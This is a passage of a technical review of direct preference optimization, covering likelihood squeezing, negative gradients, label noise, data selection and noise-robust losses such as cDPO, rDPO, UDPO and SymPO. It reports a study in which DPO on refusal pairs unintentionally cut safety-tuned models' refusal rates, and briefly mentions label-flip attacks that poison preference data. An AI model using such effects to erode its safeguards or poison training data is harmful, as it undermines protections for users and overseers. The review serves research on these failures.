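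Cho and colleagues saw a similar loss of probability when they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Both responses became less likely, the rejected one faster, and the probability they lost went to responses outside the pair. But 100 epochs is far more than usual, and the result does not hold for every model. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, and the chosen responses became more likely while the rejected ones became less likely. Both became less likely when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on a different dataset. They suggest that a larger model and more distinct responses make it easier to raise the probability of the chosen response while lowering that of the rejected one.

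### What this means for noisy pairs

When a label is flipped, the negative push lowers the probability of the better response. Suppose an annotator marks "distance" as chosen and "tilt" as rejected. One step of the same size as in the table takes "tilt" from 60% to 28% and "distance" from 10% to 34%, which makes the misconception more likely than the correct answer. Even without the positive push, lowering the probability of "tilt" raises the probability of both wrong answers.

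A rejected response that is already unlikely under the model causes a different problem, even if the label is correct. The response has almost no probability to lose, so the training step mostly moves probability between responses outside the pair. This matters for offline datasets, in which other models or people wrote the responses. Such responses are called off-policy, while those that the model in training generates itself are on-policy. Off-policy responses are more likely to contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

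The two problems can occur in the same pair. Suppose a stronger model wrote an excellent answer in a style the policy seldom uses, and the annotator rejected it by mistake. Training then makes that answer even less likely and makes the responses the policy already favors more likely. Correcting the label would fix this pair, but correcting every label in the dataset would not stop the squeezing caused by unlikely responses that were rightly rejected. That is one reason to weaken, or gate, the push on the rejected response separately from the rest of the pair.

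How the two costs compare in size is unclear. Neither Ren nor Cho and colleagues varied the noise rate in these experiments.

### When pushing down helps

The negative gradient is still worth keeping. Tajwar and colleagues compared methods that lower the likelihood of bad responses, such as DPO, with methods that only raise the likelihood of good ones. They began with an artificial task in which each response was a sequence of ten tokens and the true reward was known. The methods with a negative gradient found better policies from the same data. One of the other methods closed most of the gap when they added a term that lowered the likelihood of bad responses, so the negative gradient itself seems to be responsible for the improvement.

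DPO's advantage over supervised training on the preferred responses depended on how often the reference model already produced good responses. In one test with language models, the shortest response was the best, and DPO learned much faster because the reference model rarely produced short responses. In another, the reference model already often produced responses of the best length, and the two methods did about equally well. DPO also achieved larger gains in reward on two ordinary preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback.

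Tajwar and colleagues give a theoretical explanation close to Ren's. The probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to the policy's most likely outputs, which they call mode-seeking behaviour. This speeds up learning if those outputs are good, because probability concentrates on them instead of spreading over everything that resembles a good response. They also prove that a negative gradient can make the chosen response's likelihood rise faster if the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods do not point in similar directions. So squeezing and fast learning are largely the same redistribution of probability, and whether it helps depends on which outputs are already likely under the policy.

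In a controlled task, Huo and colleagues gradually increased the weight on negative examples relative to positive ones. A moderate weight raised the reward above what positive examples alone could achieve, but a large one made performance collapse. Their theory, which assumes that the weights stay fixed and that training keeps reusing the same examples, predicts that the policy generally keeps drifting when the positive and negative weights are equal. DPO weights the chosen and rejected responses in each pair equally, so it depends on the pair's shrinking coefficient to slow the drift.

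In another experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on arithmetic puzzles, using a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers. After DPO, only 66% of its answers were valid expressions, compared with over 99% for three methods that control the negative updates in other ways. Training repeatedly on the same old failures is a hard case for DPO, but offline training for several epochs also reuses rejected responses, on a smaller scale.

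### How the two halves change roles during training

Measurements of likelihood, such as Ren's, show the combined effect of pushing a model toward chosen responses and away from rejected ones. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) measured the two effects separately. They finished training a model and recorded its answers to held-out prompts. They then calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether each half of the DPO gradient would make those answers more or less likely. The calculation uses the inner product of two gradients, and it closely matched the real effect of single updates.

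The models were Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, trained on UltraFeedback. For new prompts from UltraFeedback, the positive half caused most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the negative half had no clear effect. For prompts from HH-RLHF, which the training data did not include, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the negative half moved it away. These effects later reversed, between steps 120 and 150 in the Qwen run.

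Pushing the model away from the final answers is not necessarily harmful, because those answers may not be good. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed each half while it opposed the final answers. The win rate was lower than with full DPO both when they trained without the negative half early on and when they continued without the positive half later. They conclude that each half acts as a brake on the other while it opposes the final answers.

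They use these results to warn against explaining a whole DPO run by the squeezing from a single update. The warning is fair, but the late phase may fit Ren's account better than they allow. Near the end of training, the model's most likely outputs are close to its final answers, so a negative push that raises the probability of those outputs would also move the model towards its final answers. This does not explain why the negative half had no clear effect on the UltraFeedback prompts.

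The switch does not depend on off-policy data. Wang and colleagues found a similar switch in a single run of online DPO, where the policy generated new pairs throughout training and a reward model ranked them.

Another schedule begins with most of the weight on the positive half and gradually moves it to the negative half. With standard DPO, Qwen3-1.7B won 72% of comparisons against its version from before preference training, and with the alternative schedules reported, it won between 84% and 88%. Llama3-8B won 67% with standard DPO and 70% to 78% with the schedules. An AI judge made these comparisons without correcting for length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain. The schedule treats every pair alike, so it changes when the negative push happens without separating good rejections from mistaken ones.

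Pushing a model away from incorrect answers has similarly mixed effects in reinforcement learning. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model generates a group of answers to each question, and training raises the likelihood of the correct ones and lowers that of the incorrect ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that some correct answers barely gained likelihood after an update, or lost it. The worst cases involved "incorrect" answers that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. Without the negative updates, the correct answers generally gained much more likelihood. But when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, its average score on mathematics tests fell by 1.3%.

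## Pairs that carry little information

Low-information pairs already have the right label, so correcting labels does nothing for them.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows formally that a small DPO step changes a response's log-likelihood in proportion to the difference between how often the response truly beats the responses it is paired with and how often the policy's margins predict that it will. If a response wins 90% of the time, its log-likelihood rises when the policy predicts 60% and does not change when the policy already predicts 90%. A response that never appears in the data gets no update.

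This result treats responses as independent. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as predicted. But after one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses, which let an update for one change the likelihood of another.

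### Responses that are too alike

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on small models using a single prompt, which asked whether the model would say a given statement, with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 40 percentage points.

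The reversal was temporary. By step 25 almost all of the probability had moved to " no" and " No", tokens that differ from "No" only in a leading space or a capital letter. The run showed both what Razin and colleagues call benign displacement, where the probability goes to equally good responses, and what they call catastrophic displacement, where it goes to much worse ones.

The four-word example in the previous section cannot produce this effect, because it treated each word's logit as a separate parameter. A real model computes its logits from shared quantities. It summarises the text so far in a vector h, the hidden embedding, and each token i has its own vector W_i. The token's logit is the inner product W_i · h. Training on a pair moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected, so every token's logit changes in proportion to

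W_i · (W_chosen − W_rejected)

A made-up example with two-number vectors shows how "Yes" can gain probability. The vectors for "No" and "Never" differ by (0.5, 1), and the table shows one large step in that direction.

| Answer | Vector | Change in logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 0.5) | 0 | 85% | 65% |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.5, −0.5) | −1.25 | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +1.5 | 10% | 34% |

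Both words in the pair are negative, so most of what they share cancels in the subtraction. "Never" is more emphatic, so the remainder points slightly towards agreement. The margin between the two words grows, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains probability. Unlike in the squeezing effect, the output that gains was not already the model's most likely one.

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each token matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a score for how strongly a pair will push down its own chosen response, called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

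CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The first term is large when the two responses produce similar embeddings, because pushing down the rejected response then also lowers the probability of the chosen one. The second term reflects the direct upward push on the chosen response. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data. The derivation assumes that training can move the embeddings freely, and it replaces a set of coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, with 1.

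The CHES score was tested by training three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on separate sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each set centred on a different percentile of the score. Sets at higher percentiles caused larger drops in the likelihood of the chosen responses, while the lowest-scoring sets raised it. The ranking was the same in AlpacaFarm.

CHES partly measures length. Over 99% of the inner products between embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If H⁺ is (2, 1), a rejected response with H⁻ = (1, 0.5) scores −2.5, and one with H⁻ = (4, 2) scores 5, although both point in the same direction as H⁺. High-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected responses. Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version for filtering.

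In their paper on the Smaug models, Pal and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier explanation for displacement, attributing it to pairs with small edit distances, whose responses differ in only a few tokens. To see how this could happen, suppose the preferred solution says "3 × 4 = 12, so" and the rejected one says "3 × 4 = 13, so", and both continue with the same words. DPO raises the probability of "so" after 12 and lowers it after 13. If the two contexts have nearly the same embedding, both pushes act on nearly the same logits. Each push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the policy's probability of "so" in that context. If p is 0.9 after 12 and 0.6 after 13, the downward push is four times as strong as the upward one, so an ordinary word in the correct solution becomes less likely.

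Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement in UltraFeedback or AlpacaFarm. The chosen responses gained likelihood at almost every percentile of edit distance. But independently written answers to an open question seldom differ by one token, so this finding may not apply to Smaug's case, where a solution can be wrong by a single digit.

The most worrying result in "Unintentional Unalignment" is that DPO made two models refuse fewer unsafe requests, although nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, each wrote two responses to every prompt in a set of a few hundred such requests. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from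 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the labels on the tied pairs were not the cause.

They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES, which is fewer than 20 pairs per model given the dataset's size. Most of the low-scoring pairs contained a refusal and a compliant answer. Training on the kept pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rate dropped again. The four conditions in the main comparison don't include a random subset of the same size, so some of the benefit could come from training on less data. However, separate runs on pairs with two refusals and on pairs with two non-refusals both lowered the refusal rate, which supports the paper's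 explanation.

The filter reduced displacement but did not stop it. The average log-likelihood of the chosen responses still fell by 45.7 for Gemma and 27.7 for Llama, compared with 59.2 and 48.1 without the filter. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss raised the log-likelihood by 20.2 and 28.6, but improved refusal rates less than filtering did. A fall in the chosen response's likelihood is therefore a poor measure of harm, which depends more on which responses gain the probability.

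### Responses that are already far apart

At the other extreme, a pair adds almost nothing to training because its coefficient is close to zero. At a margin of 6 the coefficient is 0.0025, so it would take about 200 such pairs to match the coefficient of one new pair, and the computer would still have to process all of them.

Every pair starts with a margin of zero, however wide the gap in quality between its two responses. The margin grows faster when the rejected response is nonsense than when it contains a subtle error. How soon the coefficient falls also depends on β. If the two log-likelihood gains differ by 30, the coefficient is 0.05 at β = 0.1 but still 0.43 at β = 0.01. By the time the coefficient is small, training has already made the rejected response much less likely, and any squeezing this causes has already happened.

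Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, measured how quickly the usefulness of pairs changes during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions and ranked the pairs by estimated usefulness at steps 50, 150 and 250. The rank correlation between the early and late checkpoints was below 0.5. A filter applied once before training will therefore keep many pairs that later become useless, and may discard some that would have become useful. Their method scores a fresh pool of pairs at intervals and skips the gradient computation for those with low scores.

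### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Some pairs keep a high loss throughout training. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that many of these are correctly labelled but beyond the model's ability, and that training on them does harm. (This is a different team from Gao, Alon and Metzler, who varied the noise rate.)

One study measured each pair's difficulty by its validation loss. It split the dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO and computed each model's loss on the other half. Three such splits gave six models and three scores for every pair. The resulting ranking closely matched one from a measure that takes more compute, the training step after which a pair's margin stays above 0.4, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. Pairs also became learnable in much the same order across 40 runs with four models and different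 training subsets.

The team then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs from Argilla. Models trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs did better than models trained on all of them. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average. Sorting the easy pairs by difficulty instead of shuffling them made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

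The best cut-off was higher for larger models. In ten runs each with Qwen2.5 models on the Argilla data, performance peaked when training on the easiest 64% of pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one.

Gao and colleagues took several steps to rule out other causes:

- They flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not prevent the drop in performance.
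- They mixed random pairs into every batch, in case the model was forgetting the easy pairs when it moved on to the hard ones. This did not help either.
- They raised and lowered the learning rate, again without effect.
- They flipped only the labels that a reward model disagreed with. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B.

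The first test rules out only the possibility that most of the hardest pairs were mislabelled. If 30% were mislabelled, flipping all the labels would leave 70% wrong, and performance should still get worse. The last test is better targeted, but it depends on the reward model's accuracy.

Some evidence also suggests that errors are more common among the hardest pairs. Gao and colleagues concede that the hardest pairs are "likely mislabeled", and two of the three examples they print clearly are. In one, a user asks for punctuation to be added to a line of text. The rejected response does just that, while the chosen one adds a long digression about the Alaskan coast. The drop was also larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain errors, than on the cleaner dataset. Song and colleagues' faulty HH-RLHF pairs also had a high loss.

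The effect of model size is the best evidence that the pairs are hard rather than mislabeled. Labels do not change with model size, so pairs that help the 14-billion-parameter model and hurt the 3-billion one are probably hard. But a larger model might also be better at ranking mislabeled pairs last, which would let it keep more of the remaining data. Both explanations could be partly right, and a filter on validation loss removes both kinds of pair.

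With half of UltraFeedback removed, the length-controlled win rate rose to 27.1% for Mistral and 24.9% for Llama. The DPO scores in this comparison came from an earlier paper, and the filtered models tend to write longer answers. However, Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 30.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.5% with half the data. Restoring another 10% of the pairs raised it to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the answer format and partly to the removal of mathematical pairs, which tend to be difficult and evidently improve skills that a chat benchmark does not measure.

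Difficulty also has more than one component. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) separate prompt complexity from the gap in quality between the responses. The two are nearly uncorrelated in UltraFeedback (0.12). Ordinary DPO's win rate against the pre-DPO model was 22.2 percentage points lower on complex prompts with similar responses than on simple prompts with clearly different ones. This shows where DPO helps least, but it doesn't show whether training on those pairs does harm.

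### Chosen quality, rejected quality and the gap between them

Researchers disagree about what makes a pair worth including. The Olmo 3 team holds that the gap between the two responses matters most. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that it is the quality of the chosen response. (They are not the Pan and colleagues who audited HH-RLHF.)

Their argument starts from the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently:

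π(y) ∝ (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β) × π_ref(y)

Here π_w(y) is how often a response appears as chosen and π_l(y) is how often it appears as rejected. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gets about a thousandfold boost. The rejected responses matter where they overlap with the chosen ones, so making them worse where there are no chosen responses changes little.

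The experiments used a reward model to sort five responses per prompt into quality tiers, then ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7% before DPO.

| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
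| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, lowering the quality of the chosen response by three tiers reduced performance by 10.7 points, while raising the rejected response by three tiers reduced it by 2.9. A second experiment separated the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the quality gap between the two responses. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

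The best-and-high pairs still worked well. This does not necessarily contradict Razin and colleagues, because responses of similar quality need not be similar in the sense that CHES measures. Two good answers to an open question can differ in almost every sentence, whereas two refusals from the same model have nearly the same content.

Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, trace uninformative pairs to unclear or incomplete prompts. They had Llama-3-8B write several responses to each of 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts. When the prompt was clear and complete, both the best and the worst responses were better. They argue that both improvements help, because a pair with a trivially bad rejected response soon has a negligible coefficient in the DPO gradient.

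To improve the data, one study had a model generate two responses to each of 32,000 prompts. If either response scored below a threshold, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote the prompt, and the model answered again, up to three times. DPO on the resulting pairs gave Llama-3-8B a length-controlled win rate of 18.8% on AlpacaEval, against 11.9% with the original prompts. Mistral-7B rose from 13.0% to 14.6%. Filtering the original data instead lowered Llama's win rate to 9.0%. Pairs from weak prompts therefore had some value, although only about the top 30% of the initial responses reached the rewriting threshold, and a filter that strict would discard most of the data.

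These results fit Pan and colleagues' account as well as Lee and colleagues' own. Rewriting improved both the chosen and the rejected responses, so the gain could come entirely from the better chosen responses. The tier experiment doesn't support the idea that better rejected responses help, since the worst ones gave the best results. But even those were real attempts at an answer, and trivial failures might have a different effect.

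Cai and colleagues do find that the rejected response has a clear effect. They kept the prompts and chosen responses fixed and changed only which model wrote the rejected ones, which had all failed verification. For students of 7 to 72 billion parameters, rejected responses from a smaller model worked better than the student's own. With a 14-billion-parameter student, rejected responses from a 3-billion-parameter model raised accuracy by 3.1 points on code and 1.9 on mathematics. When they gradually replaced rejected responses from the student-scale model with ones from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on code rose from 59.7% to 63.3%.

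A wider quality gap cannot be the whole explanation. In a further test, they drew eight candidates per prompt from one model and chose rejected responses to which the reference model assigned either a higher or a lower likelihood. They kept a prompt only if the chosen candidates passed the same fraction of unit tests and had similar lengths. The less likely responses still gave better results, 63.1% against 61.9% in the clearest case. Their explanation is that a student's own failures are often near misses that share most of their features with the correct program. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest gives a sharper contrast than one that fails only when every number is negative.

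This fits poorly with the squeezing account, in which unlikely rejected responses do the most harm. The benefit has a limit, since gibberish added little. Even real failures reassigned to the wrong prompts beat gibberish by up to 1.3 points, and the same code with its tokens shuffled beat it by up to 0.7. The useful rejected responses seem to fall between near misses and nonsense.

The difference in training stage probably explains most of the apparent conflict with Pan and colleagues. Their model had never trained on the chosen responses, so it had much to learn from them. Supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses alone raised its score from 12.7% to 35.8%, close to the 37.6% it reached with DPO when the rejected responses came from the current policy. Cai and colleagues' students had already trained on about 76,000 answers from the same kind of teacher, so more of the remaining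 improvement was left to come from the rejected responses. The effect sizes are also compatible, since changing the rejected responses moved the score by about three points in both experiments, though on different benchmarks.

The sharpest disagreement is between Gao and colleagues, who discard the pairs with the highest loss, and Wu and colleagues, who look for what they call "stable confident errors". With p = σ(m), the probability that the policy assigns to the label, they define a pair's gradient utility as

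GU = (1 − p)² / (p(1 − p) + ε)

The numerator is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the margin, the denominator is the curvature, and ε is a small constant. Without ε, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)/p, which equals e^(−m).

| Margin m | Pair coefficient | Gradient utility, ε near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 54.6 |

For a single margin, gradient utility ranks pairs in the same order as the DPO loss, with the most contradicted labels first. The curvature term changes only the spacing between pairs. In the full method, the curvature term can also change the order, because Wu and colleagues train with a related loss that scores each response separately, then add the two scores and divide by length. They report that dropping the term reduced performance by 2.9 points on each of two harder mathematics benchmarks.

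The two teams may give opposite advice because they used different data. Wu and colleagues used mathematical problems with correct chosen solutions and incorrect rejected ones, so a high loss nearly always meant that the policy was wrong. In UltraFeedback, a high loss can also mean that the label is wrong, and a rule that favours high-loss pairs would then favour pairs with flipped labels. The disagreement may also come from when each team measured difficulty. Wu and colleagues scored pairs against the current policy, which may learn them a hundred steps later, while Gao and colleagues removed pairs that remained difficult for models already trained on half the dataset. Neither team tested these explanations directly by applying both rules to the same model and data while varying the share of flipped labels.

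## Corrections that assume one noise rate for all pairs

The simplest way to account for wrong labels is to assume that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped and adjust the loss accordingly. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library for training language models, describes a single setting for ε, which takes a value between 0 and 0.5. Two different corrections use this setting, and they change the pair coefficient in opposite directions.

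### Label smoothing

Mitchell proposed the first correction in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO). It mixes the loss on the recorded label with the loss on the reversed label:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m), where L(m) = −log σ(m)

This is label smoothing, an old technique from classification that replaces a certain label with a slightly doubtful one. Since σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the pair coefficient becomes

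(1 − ε) σ(−m) − ε σ(m) = σ(−m) − ε

The coefficient is zero when σ(−m) = ε, which for ε = 0.2 means a margin of 1.39. Above that margin, the coefficient is negative, so training lowers the probability of the chosen response and raises that of the rejected one until the margin falls back to 1.39. DPO has no such stopping point on a pair with one label. With cDPO, a flipped pair can push the margin only as far as 1.39 in the wrong direction. Training also stops pushing down the rejected response at that point, which should limit squeezing.

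But cDPO adds to the shrinkage that noise causes, because smoothing the labels has the same effect as flipping a fraction of them again. In the earlier example of a 90% preference with a fifth of labels flipped, 74% of recorded labels favour the better response, which lowers DPO's target margin from 2.20 to 1.05. Smoothing at the same rate lowers the 74% to 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64%, and the target margin to 0.59.

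### The unbiased loss

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss C that equals the clean DPO loss once it is averaged over the possible flips. It has to satisfy two equations, one for each order of the responses:

(1 − ε) C(m) + ε C(−m) = L(m)

(1 − ε) C(−m) + ε C(m) = L(−m)

Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives the robust DPO (rDPO) loss:

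C(m) = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

For example, if the policy favours the truly better response by a margin of 2, the clean loss is 0.13. At ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.54 if the label is right and 2.79 if it is flipped. Weighted by their probabilities of 80% and 20%, these average 0.13, which equals the clean loss. With many labels per pair, the target margin returns to its clean value, which is 2.20 in the earlier example.

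The coefficient is now

σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2 the added constant is 0.33, and at ε = 0.4 it is 2, more than twice the largest coefficient DPO can give. The constant does not shrink as the margin grows, so on a pair with a single label the loss falls towards minus infinity and the gradient never vanishes. The added term is a fixed multiple of the unweighted objective that raises the chosen response's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues tried that objective as a baseline, and their model ended up repeating the word "when". Conflicting labels on the same or similar pairs would cancel much of the added term, but when each pair has only one label, the cancelling depends on how the policy generalises between pairs.

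Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO also makes larger updates than DPO on flipped pairs, which move the model further in the wrong direction, but they argue that the average update still improves because most labels are correct. For example, with 10% flips and a margin of 3 in favour of the better response, flipped pairs supply 69% of DPO's total coefficient but 41% of rDPO's. Their share falls because rDPO adds more total weight to the correct pairs than to the flipped ones.

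### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee for rDPO covers log-linear policies, which amounts to a language model with everything frozen except its last layer. It also assumes that the flip rate is known and that the starting model's responses cover the relevant range of features. Under those conditions, with d trainable parameters and n pairs, the error in the learned parameters is at most of the order of

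1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

rDPO therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to match DPO on clean labels, the same factor as for detecting a mild preference by counting noisy labels. It removes the bias but does not recover the information lost to noise. For neural networks in general, the bound also contains a term that more data does not remove.

The cost also shows up as variance. On one pair, the corrected loss varies with the flip by

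ε(1 − ε) m² / (1 − 2ε)²

which is 0.44m² at 20% flips and 6m² at 40%. A few flipped pairs with large margins can therefore swing an update a long way.

In practice nobody knows ε, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation. If a share q of recorded labels favours a response and the developer assumes a rate e, rDPO aims for a preference probability of

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

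If the true preference is 90% and 20% of labels are flipped, the observed preference is q = 74%. Correcting for an assumed flip rate of 15% gives a target of 84%. Assuming 26% gives a target of 100%, which no finite margin can reach, so the policy is trained as if a strong preference were certain. Estimates of the flip rate for HH-RLHF alone range from about 15% to 26%.

### One constant for every pair

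Both methods apply the same correction to every pair, without trying to find the bad ones. The two pairs about winter both had a margin of −2, though one was flipped and the other was correct but hard. DPO gives both a coefficient of 0.88, cDPO gives both 0.68, and rDPO gives both 1.21. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* groups cDPO and rDPO together as global corrections for this reason. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adds that rDPO should work well when flips are independent and equally likely in both directions. That assumption fails when an attacker picks which labels to flip or an annotator has a consistent misconception.

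The two methods are really one method with opposite signs. At ε = 0.2, rDPO gives the recorded label a weight of 1.33 and the reversed label −0.33, which is label smoothing at a negative rate. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, worked out for ordinary classification when each sign is right. Let s be the amount of smoothing that would work best on clean labels, where it can help by keeping a model from becoming overconfident. With a flip rate of ε, the best amount is

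(s − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If s is 0.05, the best smoothing rate is 0.03 when 2% of labels are flipped and −0.25 when 20% are flipped. In experiments on classification datasets, positive smoothing also did better at low noise and negative smoothing did better at high noise.

That result holds on average over the noise, but a dataset with one label per example has little noise to average over. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) studies examples that appear only a few times and reaches a different conclusion. If a model memorises a single wrong label, a loss correction like rDPO's pushes it towards confidence in that label, while label smoothing keeps it less certain. Most preference pairs have only one label, so at a 20% flip rate that label is wrong 20% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels would lower the error rate to about 10%, and the majority of nine to about 2%.

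The choice between cDPO and rDPO seems to depend on how much the policy memorises. rDPO's averaging can help if the policy learns general tendencies from many similar pairs, but cDPO's finite margin looks safer if the policy fits pairs one by one over several epochs. Both classification papers predate DPO, so this is an extrapolation.

### Correcting the prediction instead of the loss

There is a third correction with a single noise rate, and it behaves quite differently. If the policy's margin implies that the chosen response is better with probability σ(m), the probability of seeing the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). The natural loss is the negative logarithm of that:

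L = −log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]

Up to a constant, this is the UDPO loss in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had already written down the same formula, and they derive cDPO as an upper bound on it. They did not use the formula itself because its average over label flips is not the clean DPO loss. They are right about the average, but it matters little because, with many labels and the right ε, the minimum is still at the clean target.

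*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) drew this distinction before DPO existed. It calls the kind of adjustment rDPO makes a backward correction and the kind UDPO makes a forward correction. The forward correction did better in the paper's tests on images and film reviews.

The UDPO coefficient has a simple reading. Let w be the probability that the label is right, given both the flip rate and the policy's own view of the pair:

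w = (1 − ε) σ(m) / [(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]

The coefficient is then w − σ(m). At ε = 0.2 and m = −2, the policy gives the label a 12% chance, w is 35%, and the coefficient is 0.23. At m = −4 the coefficient falls to 0.05 because the label is much more likely to have been flipped. The coefficient is largest, at 0.33, when m = −0.69. A single assumed noise rate can therefore produce very different weights for different pairs.

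The UDPO paper also proves that overestimating the noise rate does no harm, and says that rDPO lacks this property. I would not put much weight on this advantage, because the proof assumes that every true preference is certain. In that case the ideal margin is infinite, and rDPO's margin also goes to infinity when the rate is set too high. For a 90% preference, UDPO has the same target as rDPO, (q − e)/(1 − 2e), and an overestimate distorts it in the same way. The two losses differ in how they treat a strongly contradicted label.

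### Symmetric losses

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid estimating ε altogether. Their method, SymPO, uses a loss ℓ that satisfies

ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K

for some constant K. The DPO loss does not qualify, since the sum is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 3.10 at a margin of 3. For a loss that does, the average over flips is

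(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK

Noise scales the loss down and adds a constant, so the policy that is best on clean labels is also best on noisy ones, as long as the noise rate ε is below one half. The training code does not need to include ε.

Nishimori and colleagues extend this to lopsided noise. Store each pair as a first and a second response, and suppose that labels are wrong at rate ε₁ when the first is truly better and at rate ε₂ when the second is. Swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged. So one can toss a coin for each pair and swap on heads. Afterwards both kinds of label have the same error rate,

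π ε₁ + (1 − π) ε₂

where π is the share of pairs in which the first response was originally better. In their example π is 0.8, ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is 0.5, which is equivalent to uniform noise of 10%.

The proof equalises the error rates only on average across the dataset, so it covers an annotator who tends to click on whichever response appears first, provided the order is random, but not one who is biased towards some kind of content. The earlier labeller reverses a fifth of the short answer's wins and none of its losses, so most of the recorded labels favour the long answer, and a symmetric loss learns to prefer it, as DPO does. Yet if the short answer is always stored first, the formula treats these errors as harmless uniform noise of 12%. The paper's own motivating case, an annotator who always favours GPT-4 over an older model, is also a content bias.

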